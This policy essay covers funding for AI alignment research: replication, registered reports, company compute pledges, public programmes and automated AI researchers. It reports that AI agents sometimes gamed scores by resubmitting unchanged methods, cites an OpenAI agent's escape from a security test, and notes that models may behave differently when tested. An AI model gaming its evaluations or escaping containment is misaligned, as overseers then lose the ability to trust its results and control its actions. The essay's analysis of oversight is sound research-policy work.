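Alignment experiments are often easier to check than experiments in biology. The disputed experiments in the Baltimore case required mice and months of work, and nobody repeated them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each new training method took about half an hour on a single chip. Another team with the code, the data and the same open model could repeat the work in a day. Somebody is more likely to catch bad work when experiments are easy to repeat.

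Replication is harder with a company's own model, because the company can change or withdraw it. A replicator needs the same version, so companies would have to keep old versions available for an agreed period.

Chen and colleagues also recorded each method in a short paper, without results, and froze the text before anyone saw a score, so neither a person nor a program could rewrite the reasoning to suit the outcome. These are the registered reports that Heather Douglas wants for curiosity-driven science, and a funder could ask for them now.

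### Evidence of useful work

Sarewitz would judge the research by whether technology built on it works. That test is weaker for alignment research, because a chatbot can work well for millions of customers and still behave dangerously in a situation nobody tried. Bengio and colleagues write that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, and that advanced systems may behave differently during testing.

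A fall in risk is hard to observe, which suggests that funders could look at four things that are easier to observe. Each can mislead a funder who relies on it alone.

- Replication: an independent team gets the same result. Setting aside 5 percent of the hypothetical £100 million would pay for 100 replications at £50,000, the size of the Alignment Project's smallest grants. But a result can be repeatable and still not matter.
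- Predictions made in advance: a team might predict that its lie detector will catch at least 80 of 100 deceptive answers from a model that has not yet come out. If it catches 55, the team was wrong and everyone can see it. Researchers may respond by making only safe predictions.
- Adoption: developers start to use the method. They have most reason to use methods that also improve the product, so adoption is better evidence of usefulness than of safety.
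- Access: a public record shows who examined which model, how long after the company's own staff, and whether the company could stop them publishing. This shows whether outsiders could have found a problem, not whether they looked well.

Deliberate attempts to break a safety method deserve particular weight, because one clear failure can show that a safeguard doesn't always work, even if it has passed a hundred tests. Members of the extended peer community that Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted could help choose which failures to test for, but specialists would still have to judge whether a mathematical proof is sound.

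### When somebody breaks the terms

Each of the three sides could break the bargain. Researchers are easier to hold to it than governments, because the Alignment Project already pays in arrears and can ask for money back. American scientists won their cases against the government in 2025 and 2026 when they could cite a specific text, so alignment researchers would want the grounds for ending a grant put in writing. They would also want money for the grant's full term set aside at the start.

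Companies have made the largest promises, but outsiders have the least recourse if those promises are broken. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Nobody outside the company had a contract to enforce that pledge. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

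The value of a legal remedy depends largely on who may use it. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes draft legislation that would let the government block a model posing an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could ask a court to act, whereas universities could enforce the limit on overhead changes themselves. Like those universities, a researcher whose access a company has wrongly cut off should be able to sue without waiting for a government department to act.

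### Proposals for public programmes

The most ambitious proposal came from a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) would have the government compel the leading AI companies to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on alignment. The project would build government data centres cut off from outside networks, give outside scientists a place to examine large models, and run a computing service for the government's own AI.

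The proposed programme resembles the wartime OSRD more than anything Bush wanted in peacetime. It would use several billion dollars to train models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, including some that officials had reason to think dangerous. The Foundation argues that this is the only way to learn what such models can do years before companies build them. The risk is that a safety programme would create the systems it was meant to guard against.

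Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, prefers exchange to compulsion. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would lead a consortium in which companies contribute model access and computing credits in return for government-funded researchers, early access to results and the right to commercialize inventions. The memo also proposes fast grants, and a fellowship costing about $40 million a year for young researchers and the people who run those grants. Agencies could start by redirecting 5 to 10 percent of their current AI research budgets. This is the easiest proposal to begin, but companies might join only for research that suits them, since the memo offers them researchers to work on "their deployment challenges".

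The Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. It also wants research programmes on ways to verify what AI developers are doing with their chips. Researchers could use these to check a company's promises as well as a foreign government's. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the Center in law and authorise its funding. Congress may still not provide the money it authorises, as happened after the CHIPS and Science Act.

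### Proposals for company contributions

Bengio and colleagues ask large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They also suggest that governments offer prizes, or promise in advance to buy a product that meets a stated standard. Advance purchase worked for COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators knew how to evaluate. It would suit a secure data centre better than a general solution to deception, which would be harder to evaluate.

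Other proposals would set shares of computing power, which is easier to measure than a research budget. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models. The government might enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Gan describes another proposal from the same group, which would set minimum shares for serving customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. The Institute for Progress would have the government encourage companies to move staff and computing power into safety research or ordinary products, but only if automated AI research became dangerous enough.

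Gan asks where extra computing power for safety should come from. His example starts with a company that uses 50 percent of its computing power for making models more capable, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. Taking more from customers reduces the services they get now. Taking it from capability research delays better models, and customers also wait longer for the computing power that this research will eventually stop needing. If customers could use most of that power immediately, the delay does more harm, and it is better to take the extra from their current share. Otherwise capability research should contribute too. In one leading company's accounts, at least 73 percent of spending on computing goes to something other than paying customers, and at that level, under Gan's model, it is better to take the extra from capability research.

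In one version of the model, safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Gan warns that such figures come from judgements about risk and are not estimates. The model is therefore more useful for comparing who bears the cost than for deciding whether safety research works.

Britain has some experience of contributions in kind. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At face value, that is up to twice what the government is spending on the lab, but the companies set the price of the credits and can probably provide them for less.

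### Objections to public money

Many people think the companies creating the risk should pay to reduce it. Kraprayoon replies that companies will fix failures that annoy customers or expose them to lawsuits, but will neglect expensive basic research and harms that arise when many AI systems interact, where nobody is clearly liable. This is a good reason for the public to choose some of the research, but a weaker one for taxpayers to bear all the cost. A levy could require companies to pay into a fund whose projects they do not choose. American drug companies have paid fees towards the regulation of their products since 1992, and critics worry that the regulator has come to depend on the money. Truthout raises a similar worry about Anthropic's draft bill, under which AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries.

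A different objection is that public money attracts weak work. Some alignment researchers would rather have no government funding at all, because they expect it to bring a flood of projects with "alignment" in the title, written and reviewed by people who do not understand the hard problems. Cancer research can tolerate a good deal of poor work because clinical trials eventually show which treatments help, but alignment has no comparable test.

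The danger comes more from growing quickly without a good test of what works than from the source of the money. Private funders also judge many proposals on superficial signs. Machine learning made rapid progress as a large field with plenty of public money because experiments showed what worked. A programme could limit the damage by growing in steps and paying people to attack its own results. It should also keep some money for questions without a convenient test, or most researchers will move to problems that are easy to score.

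Developers may use a safety method to build more capable products, as they did with human feedback, and Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability. Companies can also relabel other work as safety research. Suppose a company spends £9 billion on AI research, £1 billion of it on safety, and the law requires a third. The company could move £2 billion from other research into safety, or it could relabel £2 billion of existing work on product reliability as safety. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but the purpose of the training is much harder to determine. Outside auditors could examine a sample of projects and ask how each would have differed if the company had cared only about sales.

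Governments can also blur the line between alignment research and research that uses AI. In the Washington Examiner's *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (2026), Suresh Garimella, president of the University of Arizona, cites an OpenAI agent's escape from a security test to argue for at least $3 billion a year for the Genesis Mission. He wants the mission to build in security from the start, but most of the money would pay for AI-enabled science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports a similar pledge at a time when total federal research funding is due to fall. A bargain for alignment should therefore define what it pays for by the research question, not by whether the project involves AI.

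### If AI systems do the research

Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that money will soon buy something different. They gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, including deception, flattery of users' opinions and giving in to prompts designed to defeat safeguards. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and saw the scores on public tests. For all ten failures, the top method also improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen.

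For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for a researcher working eight hours.

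The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike the people, the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and the winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Two of the three researchers also had ties to Anthropic, which sells the model. Still, giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, close to the 72 percent scored by the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the same ten failures.

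Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only cases that the monitors caught and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed.

All ten failures already had public tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems where people must judge answers they cannot easily check, because mistakes may pass unnoticed. Resolution's Geoffrey Irving is one of its four authors. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction and do not claim that their results extend to problems where answers are hard to check.

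If fixes for measurable failures become this cheap, a public programme should buy fewer of them and instead pay for tests that neither the agents nor the companies have seen, people to check the results, and research on problems that nobody yet knows how to score. The programme would also depend more on the companies, since they would own the agents doing the research as well as the models being studied.

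### A specimen list of terms

In the table, "inference" marks a term that comes from comparing alignment research with the postwar bargain, not from a named proposal.

| Term | Where it comes from | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers promise methods, tests and warnings, not a measured fall in risk | Inference | Good: agencies have long funded research without a measured return |
| Researchers choose their questions within a broad list of problems | Inference | Good: the National Institutes of Health and the Office of Naval Research |
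| Researchers record methods and predictions before seeing results | Chen and colleagues, for automated research | Some: journals accept registered reports |
| The funder reserves money for replication and for attacks on its own results | Inference | Little: untested as a fixed share |
| Researchers publish by default, after an independent check for dangerous uses | Resolution's policy; the independent check is an inference | Some: nobody has tested who should decide |
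| Companies let grant holders examine unreleased models | Bengio and colleagues, for auditors; extended by inference | Little: access now depends on the company's consent |
| Companies pay into a fund and do not choose its projects | Inference | Some: drug companies' fees |
| Government sets aside the money in advance and can end a grant only on written grounds | Inference | Some: specific legal conditions held up in court |
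| Researchers can sue a company that breaks an access agreement | Inference | Untested for AI models |
| Regular reviews ask whether the work is on track, and can recommend slowing development | *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, for a government project | Untested |

Most of the terms that lack precedent are those that bind companies. A government could adopt several of the other terms in its next round of grants without anyone else's approval.

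The order of the bargain's terms matters too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an OpenAI policy framework because its list of obligations was really a sequence, with prerequisites that OpenAI had not stated. In a bargain for alignment research, access is the main prerequisite. Until companies grant it, outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on a current model or test a prediction about the next one, and reviewers will have to rely on the companies' word about whether the work is on track.
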